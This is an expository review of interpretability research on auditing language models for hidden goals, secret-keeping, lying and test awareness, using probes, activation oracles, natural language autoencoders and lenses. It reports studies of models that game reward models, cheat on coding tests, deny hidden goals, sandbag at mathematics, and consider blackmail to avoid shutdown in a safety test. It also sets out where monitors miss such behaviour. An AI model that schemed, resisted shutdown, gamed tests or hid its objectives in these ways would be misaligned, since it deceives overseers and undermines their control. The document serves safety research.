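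The probe's low score makes the describers' failure weaker evidence against them. The probe had no information about the invented people beyond its labels, and it got only a quarter of the answers right. The fine-tuned model may not retrieve someone's favourite food when it reads their name, and no method can read out a fact that isn't in the activation.

Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of the shuffled test, using activation oracles. The oracles had trained only on the original model, so they couldn't have learned the facts themselves. They answered correctly about 14% of the time on the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5. This is reasonable evidence that an oracle can read something that is in neither the text nor its own memory. An oracle is still a poor way to find out what a model has learned, because the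 fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly.

Another control removes the text from the activation. Karvonen and colleagues ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and gave the oracle only the difference, in which the prompt's content should largely cancel. An investigator could typically identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, from these differences about as well as with a specialised method that needs tuning for each task.

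### How much of a description is invented

NLA explanations often contain details that readers can check against the source text. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out checkable claims and compare them with the text. The explanations for Opus 4.6 were right about broad themes more often than about names and quotations, and even the false claims were usually related to the text. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The team therefore reads explanations for repeated themes and gives little weight to any single detail.

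Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that between 76% and 93% of the claims in explanations from the four NLAs Anthropic released for open models were absent from the source text or contradicted by it. One source text identified Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was giving somebody's real name, but gave the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

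A judge that read only one of these explanations still picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. The two results are compatible because a text's topic and style are usually enough to recognise its continuation, even if every name is wrong.

These percentages probably overstate how often a description has no basis in the activation, which is the kind of confabulation that matters here. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, Opus 4.6 has written the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the explanation mentions a rabbit. A judge comparing the explanation with the text so far would call the rabbit unsupported, but the model did go on to rhyme with "rabbit". Claims that contradict the text are harder to explain this way, but the published rates combine them with unsupported claims. Still, if an NLA gets so many checkable details wrong,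 there is little reason to trust its details about the model's thoughts, which nobody can check in the same way.

More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that false or unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation was 0.78 to 0.96, which is weaker evidence than it sounds because any two quantities that rise over a training run will correlate.

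### What a reconstruction score rewards

A high reconstruction score may not rule out guessing. An invented description shouldn't normally help to rebuild a particular activation, but it could if, for example, the two models shared a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly each time, so most of the useful information lies in the ordinary meaning of the text.

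But a false claim can help reconstruction through its ordinary meaning. A made-up quotation from a Korean chronicle helps the reconstructor find the right part of activation space almost as well as a real one. In line with this, deleting true claims from explanations hurt reconstruction the most on average, and deleting false but relevant claims hurt it more than deleting irrelevant ones, though the differences were too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true. Lek and colleagues also cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, although their explanations differed in plausibility.

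The score can also fail to reward a true statement. The NLAs scale all activations to length 1, so for an activation $h$ and a guess $u$ the squared error is $2 - 2\,h \cdot u$. Many activations may fit the same explanation. If their average is $\mu$, the expected error is $2 - 2\,\mu \cdot u$, and the best guess points along $\mu$:

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - u \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mu \rVert$$

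An explanation reduces the error only if it changes the average of the activations that remain possible. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). An explanation that correctly says "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the average of the remaining two is still zero, so the error stays at 2 and the verbaliser gains nothing by including the information.

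Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the explanation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out the second. The verbaliser's reward depends on how well the explanation helps across many levels of noise. Under this scheme, fewer claims lacked support in the source text:

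| Target model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The explanations remained about as useful as before, but well over half of the claims are still unsupported. Like the old reward, the new one is based on the activation, not on whether each sentence is true.

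### Editing the description to change the model

Steering gives more direct evidence that a description identifies something the model uses. In the couplet example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the explanation at the end of the first line and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions and subtracted one output from the other:

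$$\Delta = \hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}}$$

They then added a multiple of $\Delta$ to the model's activation at that one token. When the multiple was large enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat").

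Adding a vector that represents "mouse" might promote that word in any context, so they also tried an edit that doesn't name the desired answer. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the explanation gave a vector that made odd answers much more common, while a random vector had less effect. The original behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

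These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a direction that the model uses. They show less about the verbaliser. Making the same edit to an invented explanation might produce nearly the same $\Delta$, and so steer the model just as well, without the verbaliser ever reading the activation. Comparing the two edits would show how much the verbaliser's own description contributes to the steering.

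### What a sentence adds to a list of words

Readouts in whole sentences help most clearly with names and phrases that a token list breaks up. On the transcript in which Claude contemplates blackmail, the Jacobian lens gave only "black", while the oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". On code with a bug, the oracle lens's phrases included "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed", which identify both the mistake and the error message it will cause. A reader of the earlier word list would have seen "ERROR" but still had to find the bug.

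Sentences can also express relations, such as who lent a book to whom. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of closely related texts that differ in the answer to one question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They took the probability a judge gave the right answer after reading the explanation of the right text, and divided it by the probability it gave after reading the explanation of the other text. Early in NLA training, the typical ratio rose from between 2 and 3 to between 3 and 11. The ratio also rises if the wrong explanation becomes more misleading, and they didn't run a lens on the same pairs, so the size of the advantage over a word list is unknown.

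Gurnee and colleagues compared the two kinds of readout by having an automated investigator assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts, using either NLA explanations or the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens from a single layer. The investigator did about as well with the token lists as with the explanations on four of the transcripts. On the one about rewards for even numbers, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lists and 10.0 with the explanations. It found "reward", "contestant" and "rejection" in the list but rated them insufficient evidence that the model suspected a test. The comparison is biased towards NLAs because the answers counted as correct came from the NLA study.

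In the remaining transcript, a user writes in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and an early version of Opus 4.6 replies in Russian. According to the NLA explanations, the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The Jacobian lens listed no Russian-related words at those positions, and the investigator with the lens was marked down for reporting this. Either the lens missed the representation or the NLA explanations described one that wasn't there.

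Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the NLA reads the model's state rather than guessing from the text. The model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne", and in five transcripts with different languages, the explanations rarely mentioned any language except the one the model switched to. They later found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. However, the verbaliser is built from a Claude model too and may have learned the same association between such messages and Russian. If so, it could have inferred "Russian" from the mood of the text, as Li and colleagues' results would suggest.

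### A second model to pay for and to trust

Training an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, not counting the initial fine-tuning. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. A probe needs one inner product per position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run an NLA on every token while a model is being trained, whereas probes and SAEs might use little enough compute.

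The describer also adds its own errors. When the team turned verbalisers into question-answering oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by ten percentage points. One oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names when asked why a model had given its answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks. The team finds such errors harder to spot than an NLA's because the question suggests what a plausible answer would look like. So an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence than a "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?".

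Readers also can't tell which answers are guesses. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) notes that an oracle answers in plain text with no sign of certainty, while a probe at least returns a number that a researcher can compare with its past errors. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucination and vagueness by changing the training data, the number of layers and the method of inserting activations. They describe the oracles as only marginally more capable but much more convenient to use.

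An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. A text readout can therefore miss a concept that a probe would detect, even though the oracle can use any word.

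## Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can tell what an oracle's answer leaves out only if they know what the activation contains. They therefore train *model organisms*, models that have a known trait but don't reveal it. The trait may be a secret word, a hidden goal or a habit of cheating. Since the model's answers don't reveal the trait, a method that identifies it has probably found it in the activations, and researchers can count how often the method succeeds.

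### A word the model mustn't say

The simplest of these models play Taboo, a party game in which a player hints at a word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to hint at different words, such as "gold" or "cloud". They gave each copy a prompt that demanded the word, got a reply that didn't reveal it, and gave the activations to an oracle with the question "What is the secret word in this text?". The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals, which used the logit lens. The gap was smaller, 59% versus 52%, on a task where a larger model had to keep an instruction secret.

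These oracles had trained only on activations from the original models. An oracle trained on the secret-keeping model itself ought to do better, since it has practised on the activations it will have to read. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, a study from July 2026, found the reverse. It used 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to hide one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book"). Half of the versions gave clues, and the other half tended to refuse any request about the secret. The study then trained oracles on activations from these versions, using the same training questions each time. These are the results for versions that gave clues and had trained only on Taboo:

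| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close relative |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Versions that refused were harder for every oracle, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

The blind spot depends on the oracle's training, whichever model it is reading. When oracles from the leaf models read a model trained to hide both "leaf" and "moon", they gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf". Oracles from the moon models did the opposite.

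A likely cause is that a leaf model's activations contain traces of "leaf" whatever the text is about. The training questions are about other things, so the oracle answers them better if it learns to ignore those traces, and it may then keep ignoring them when asked about the secret.

### Does the probe recognise the word or the model?

The study also fitted linear probes to activations from all 20 versions and the original model, with the hidden word as the label. By contrast, these probes were right more than 98% of the time on every kind of prompt, while guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. They identified the hidden word even while a model was answering "What is 15 times 27?".

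That last result is suspicious because multiplication has nothing to do with leaves. The study notes that the training and test examples came from the same 20 versions. Fine-tuning probably leaves each version with quirks unrelated to its secret, and a probe could use those to identify the version and output its secret word.

A further check makes the simplest form of this explanation less likely. The study fitted probes to versions trained in one way and tested them on versions trained in another, so a "leaf" probe was tested on a leaf model that had not been used to fit it. It reports that the probes still worked across many of these combinations. However, the versions hiding a given word shared much of their training data, including conversations full of clues to that word, so the probe may be detecting the effect of those conversations on the model. A more convincing test would be to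 fit a "leaf" probe to the original model as it reads ordinary texts about leaves, and then see whether the probe responds to the leaf models.

The study also applied a variant of the logit lens to the average difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original's. The hidden word ranked high when a model was giving a clue. When models were refusing or answering unrelated questions, some of the results were close to those with shuffled labels. On those prompts, either the lens missed a concept that was present or the probe was detecting something other than the concept, and these results don't show which.

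The probe also had a much easier task than the oracle. It was trained on examples of six labels and had to choose among them, while the oracle had to produce the word from its whole vocabulary. An auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding has no labels to train a probe with, but can still question an oracle.

Probes inside the oracle support the idea that it takes in the hidden word without reporting it. When a leaf oracle read leaf models that were giving clues, its output layer put "leaf" at a median rank of 8,788, compared with 3 for the oracle trained on the original model. A probe on the leaf oracle's activations at the same depth could still tell the five hidden words apart 93% of the time. The probe may also have been detecting which model the oracle was reading, so an ablation gives better evidence. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23 generally restored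 more of the hidden word's probability than removing it anywhere else, which would be hard to explain if the word had never reached those layers.

### "Reward" and "bias"

A hidden objective is closer to what auditors worry about than a secret word. Anthropic trained a model with such an objective so that four teams of researchers could investigate it in a blind auditing game. The model's objective is to get high ratings from *reward models*, which score answers during training. It has learned that they share certain biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, and it exploits these biases without disclosing that it does so.

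*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports what the Jacobian lens gives for this model just as it begins to answer. The researchers used three kinds of prompt:

- neutral questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?"
- requests that touch on one of the biases, such as a recipe for banana bread
- questions about the model itself, such as "Tell me about yourself"

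They checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the lens's top 25 tokens in the middle layers. Both words appeared consistently for all three kinds of prompt, most often when the request touched on a bias. Neither word appeared for any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden objective. With the logit lens, neither word appeared even in the model with the objective.

The baseline shows that "reward" and "bias" do not appear whenever an assistant starts to answer. The failure of the logit lens also shows that the Jacobian correction can matter a great deal, although it made little difference to the ablations on Minerva-7B.

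How the model uses these words is less clear. They appear even during a multiplication, which gives the model no bias to exploit. This suggests that the model associates them with being the assistant, regardless of the task. That helps an auditor, because an ordinary question is enough to bring the words up. But their presence in a readout doesn't show that the hidden objective influenced that particular answer. One could test for that influence by removing the two token directions and checking whether the model still puts chocolate in the banana bread.

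### Intent, or something the model has read

The same problem is more serious when the words sound like a confession. Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. They had four checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training:

1. a clean baseline
2. a model fine-tuned on invented documents about cheating on coding tasks
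3. that model after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, during which it learned to cheat
4. the cheating model after safety training, which removed some of the misbehaviour

They gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own use, and half showed a test the code had to pass. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared in the lens's top ten across the middle layers at the start of the answer.

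One prompt asked for code to check credit card numbers, a routine exercise with no opportunity to cheat on a test. The answer was forced to begin with "I", and the baseline's readout at that word included "code", "request" and "prompt". The readouts from the other three checkpoints were mostly words like "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately". Across the 40 prompts, the baseline's readouts had almost none of the deception words and the other checkpoints' readouts had many, whether or not the prompt showed a test.

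Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a representation of deceptive intent. However, the words were already common in the second checkpoint, which had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Training on many documents that connect code with cheating might make a model more likely to produce the word "fake" when given a coding task, even without any intent to cheat.

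Some of the results suggest more than an association with what the model has read. The words became more frequent when the model learned to cheat and less frequent after safety training. They were also more frequent at the word "I" than over the first 20 or so words the model wrote itself, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a possible sign that the disposition is tied to the model's identity. But practice at cheating would also strengthen the association between code and cheating, and safety training would discourage the model from talking about cheating. The words did not appear on prompts unrelated to coding, which fits both explanations because the documents and the misbehaviour both concerned code.

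A useful control would be a model that was trained on as many documents about cheating but learned not to cheat. If "secretly" and "trick" were just as common in its readouts, those words would be poor evidence of intent. They could still be useful for screening, since a model trained on many documents about cheating may be worth investigating.

### An investigator that doesn't know the answer

In these lens experiments, the researchers knew which words to count. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder test for their natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They had an AI investigator built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 examine a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective of pleasing reward models. They chose Sonnet 4.6 partly because it lacked knowledge of the earlier auditing game. The investigator could talk to the Haiku model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a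 search of the training data.

To win, the investigator had to find the root cause of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes. Their report had to establish that the model had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. This information came from invented documents that describe a study supposedly carried out at Oxford.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for a general audience, reports that investigators with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and found this described as a known reward-model bias.

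The SAE didn't reliably help. It had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. In an earlier version of the game, by Bricken and colleagues, investigators succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents and failed with one trained on other data. Directions found without labels can therefore miss a concept that is rare in the data used to find them.

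The NLA's training data didn't include the documents either, but the NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on them. It could have picked up "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation and supplied the part about reward models from memory. An auditor might not mind, because the answer would still be right and come from what the model had learned. But the answer wouldn't show that the activation itself contained the objective.

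One result suggests that the NLA was reading at least some of this from the activation. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. If an NLA could get from chocolate to reward models by memory alone, these should have done so too. Mentions of reward models also generally became more frequent as the NLA trained, so it didn't develop the kind of blind spot that the Taboo oracles did.

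The dependence on the layer is a problem in practice, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the earlier layer because other researchers had already found a feature for reward-model bias there. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers and train an NLA for each.

NLAs gave no advantage when the investigator could search only the pretraining data. That data contained the invented documents, and the investigator often found them almost at once by searching for "reward model". When it could also search the data from later training, it mostly looked there instead, and an NLA raised its win rate. Although NLAs helped explain the model's odd habits, they didn't significantly increase the number of habits the investigator found. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. That seems right, especially as, even with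 an NLA, the investigator failed in at least 85% of its attempts.

### Catching a false denial

A probe might detect that a model is lying about a hidden goal nobody has thought of, even though it can't name the goal. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained lie-detection probes on 163,016 transcripts. In half of them, the model's last reply contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. The labels come from the text alone, so nobody has to know what a particular model is hiding.

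They then tested the probes where the text doesn't contain the answer, using eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal that it denies when asked. A denial is a lie if the model has the goal in question and honest if it doesn't, so the same words can be true from one model and false from another. In one such pair, the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

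The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last, which hides a goal of underperforming in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal. The AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. That supports their explanation, but it also means that a low score could be due to either the probe or the model's beliefs, and there is no independent measure of those beliefs to show which.

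These results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, who built seven of the eight models and found probes ineffective on them earlier in 2026. The newer probes had far more varied training data. The best of them are small neural networks that combine information from many layers and tokens, so their success doesn't show that a single direction for lying exists.

The selection of cases may also have helped the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that another model had flagged from the written reasoning, and only honest denials that it hadn't flagged. They removed the reasoning before running the probe, so the answer couldn't be read directly from that text. But every lie they kept had shown in the written reasoning, and the probe might do worse on lies that don't.

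The baseline most relevant to the comparison with verbal access uses no probe. After the denial, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting the lie and to denying it again. This method had a median AUROC of 91.3% over the eight models, against 90.8% for the probe. The output probabilities can show a higher chance of admitting the lie than the model's actual answer suggests. In this test, then, most of what the probe detected was also available in words, provided that someone asked the right question and looked beyond the most likely answer.

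The probe did do better in a different test, which looked for actions that a user had not requested in long transcripts of models working as agents. With the threshold set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe caught more of the unrequested actions than the model's own probabilities did. It also caught more than a separate model that read the transcript, and it took far less compute to run.

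Neither kind of check helps if the model isn't lying at the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of the eight models to pursue its goal only with business customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials when a business customer asked about the goal, but only 2% when a user of the free version asked, at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, which in a sense believes it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tested only the free version would conclude that the model was honest.

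Researchers could also use the probe and the word list together. The probe works only if someone asks about a specific goal, and a word list containing "reward" and "bias" could suggest which one.

### How far an implanted secret resembles a real one

Narrow fine-tuning may make secrets unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it leaves clear traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. To reduce this effect, they used ordinary chat for 90% of their Taboo models' training data. Their oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, whereas the oracle in the July study found it 94% of the time in models trained only on Taboo. The two experiments also used different models, words and prompts, so we can't be sure that the training data explains the whole difference. But a goal that developed gradually during broad training might well leave a fainter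 trace than either kind of Taboo training.

In another respect, these secrets may be harder than real ones for a readout in words. The Jacobian lens is meant to find what a model is ready to say, and the Taboo models were trained not to say one particular word. A model that developed a bad behaviour by accident would not have had that training. However, Gurnee and colleagues caution that a misaligned behaviour could become so practised that it no longer involves token directions, just as Claude breaks lines at the right column without any number appearing in the readout.

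One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests uses no implanted traits, only 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely because of how their developers trained them. The probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. However, a judge model labeled answers only by whether they were false, and a model that had learned the false version as fact wouldn't be lying. True and false answers to these questions also differ in content, so the probes may have told them apart without detecting lies.

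Most of these tests also gave the method a hint that a real auditor wouldn't have. The Taboo oracle's question assumes there is a secret word, and the probes for hidden goals need a question about the right goal. The lens results depend on word lists written by people who knew what each model was hiding. An auditor could reasonably look for "fake" and "secretly" in any model, but "reward" and "bias" are less obvious choices. They are also ordinary words that could come up for many innocent reasons, and an auditor of a real model may have no clean baseline to show how often they do.

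## Audits of production models, where no answer is known

When researchers audit a commercial model that nobody has trained to keep a secret, they have no known answer to check their readings against. They can still change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, or compare readings from situations where the readings should differ. Occasionally they find evidence outside the model, such as the faulty training examples that explained Claude's replies in Russian. Without a check like these, a word list is only a hypothesis, even if the words are alarming.

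### Reading the emails in the blackmail test

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude works as an email assistant at an invented company. It learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and that the same executive plans to shut it down that day. The question is whether the model will use the affair to save itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives these Jacobian-lens readings from Sonnet 4.5, all taken before the model had written anything:

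| What the model is reading | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| The emails about the affair | "leverage", "black" (from "blackmail"), "compromise", "scandal" |
| The end of the incriminating email | "evidence", "confirmed", "leaked" |
| The announcement of the shutdown | "threat", "survival", "shutdown", "self", "preservation" |
| A time stamp showing that the shutdown is near | "destruction", "death", "shutdown" |
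| The last position before the model's turn | "leverage", "threatening", "assassination", "murder", "solution" |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model identifies an opportunity for blackmail, interprets the shutdown as a threat to its existence and considers coercion. But a model that was only following the plot might well produce much the same list, and any model would have to represent blackmail to decide against it. The team ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, and the unmodified model never attempted blackmail.

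Nobody could have used the list to predict which runs would end badly, because the activations on the emails depend only on the prompt and so are the same in every run of that prompt.

There is also no base rate for how often words like "leverage" and "murder" appear in the readout. The top ten words at 25 layers and 1,000 positions make 250,000 entries, and the team chose which of these positions to show and which words to quote. One way to get a base rate would be to give the model the same emails as a short story to summarise, and count how often those words appear in the readout.

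### Removing the words for a test

The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, which suggested that the model had recognised the scenario as artificial. To test whether this recognition affected its behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 tokens that clearly referred to artificiality, such as "scenario", "benchmark" and "mock", from the lens's top 20 on the six prompts. They removed those tokens' directions from the middle layers at every position and ran the prompts again.

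| | Unmodified model | After the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The 13 blackmail attempts are more informative than the fall from 71% to 3%. A token direction is defined by its effect on the model's tendency to produce that token, so removing 28 such directions should make the model talk less about tests even if they play no part in its decisions. The blackmail attempts do not follow from the definition of the lens, and they can be counted without interpreting a word list. If the ablation had no effect, the chance that all 13 would fall among the ablated runs would be about 1 in 10,000.

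So the ablation adds evidence that the model uses what the word list suggests it represents. It is less clear exactly what the ablation removed. The team compared the ablated model with the unmodified one, not with a model missing 28 unrelated token directions. Some of the tokens, such as "fake" and "sham", also relate to dishonesty, so removing them might have weakened the model's moral objections as well as its suspicion of a test.

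The model's written reasoning supports the team's explanation. The unmodified model typically began by calling the scenario "clearly a test of my ethics", whereas the ablated model treated the shutdown as real. The ablated model still refused to resort to blackmail in 167 of the 180 runs, usually arguing that blackmail is wrong whatever situation the model is in, so the ablation seems to have left its moral objections mostly intact.

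Concept directions can do something similar. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that when Anthropic audited that later model, inhibiting its representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the steering directions in that audit came from contrasting a prompt that says the model is being tested with a matched control prompt, without using a word list.

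### Steering with "desperate" and "calm"

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied the same blackmail test using concept directions. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The resulting directions sometimes responded to things other than emotion, so the researchers removed the components along the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral transcripts.

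Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that earlier studies of emotion in language models used texts with explicit emotion words, so their findings might reflect a word such as "devastated" rather than the meaning of the text. Sofroniew and colleagues' checks partly answer this objection. The expected emotion directions responded to prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user who has just received an eviction notice. The scores also changed when only the dose varied in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain".

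For the blackmail test, they used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often ever to blackmail anyone. They added or subtracted each direction at 5% of the typical length of an activation. These are the results for one version of the scenario:

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
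| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so disturbing the activations doesn't increase it in general. With strong steering towards "angry", the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. On coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. Steering towards "calm" reduced cheating but also made the model more likely to agree with users' mistaken claims.

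In one of the coding transcripts, the model cheated when steered towards "desperate", but its text showed no emotion. Someone reading only the transcript would have missed the cause. It is not known whether a token readout would have shown it. When Sofroniew and colleagues passed the "desperate" direction through the logit lens, they got "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", so words can express at least part of the direction. A direct test would be to steer separately with the story-based direction and the token direction for "desperate", and see whether both change the rate of blackmail.

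Unlike the blackmail word list, the emotion directions provide a scale. Sofroniew and colleagues expressed each score relative to more than 6,000 other transcripts, and prompts with unusually high "desperate" scores tended to produce more blackmail. The directions also distinguish whose emotion is represented, which the word "desperate" in a readout doesn't do. Using dialogues, the researchers fitted one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other person's, and found the two sets nearly at right angles.

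However, the directions in the blackmail experiment came from the stories and don't separate the characters in this way. The "desperate" score jumped when the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair private, which reflects his desperation rather than the assistant's. Steering also shows a direction's effect at a chosen strength, which may differ from its contribution to an ordinary run. The best evidence about that contribution is the fall from 22% to 0% when steering away from "desperate", because this weakens something the model was already representing.

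### How often Claude recognises a test

The most quoted figures on models' unspoken awareness of being tested come from natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Anthropic reports that NLAs showed signs of this awareness in Opus 4.6 on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although its output never expressed suspicion of a test. It was below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

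Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses, generated an explanation for each token, and had another model grade whether the explanation referred to a test. They counted a transcript if at least one of its explanations did, so the first figure doesn't show that Claude knows it is being tested a quarter of the time. If the 50 explanations were independent, a rate of 0.6% per explanation would produce 26% per transcript, and requiring two explanations would reduce the figure to about 4%. But explanations from the same transcript resemble each other, so the effect of counting a transcript on one explanation is hard to calculate.

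The grading also counts explanations such as "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise the style of a famous benchmark without inferring that it is being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. This shows that the grader classifies explanations accurately, but the explanations may still misdescribe the model, because NLAs are known to confabulate.

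The comparison between tests and ordinary use is more reliable because the same rule applies to both. Even there, the method can flag a transcript for its topic rather than for what the model believes. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Taking that 4% as the noise level, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test.

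The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the NLA rate was lower than the rate at which the model said it was being tested. This is partly because the sample covered only fifty tokens of a response several thousand tokens long, but even at tokens right next to the model's statement, the NLA's descriptions didn't mention a test. A low rate is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't noticed that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

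### Checking one readout against another

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to build a measure that takes much less work. They took the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", subtracted the average for a hundred unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar", and averaged the result over the middle layers. The unrelated words provide a baseline, which the readings from the blackmail emails lacked.

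They compared this score with the NLA's results at the start of about 94,000 of Opus 4.6's turns, 198 of which the NLA had flagged. The score separated the flagged turns from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 85.3%, which is good agreement for two words. It would still be hard to use as an alarm. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other turns would produce about 940 false alarms and at most 198 correct ones, where "correct" means only that the NLA also flagged the turn.

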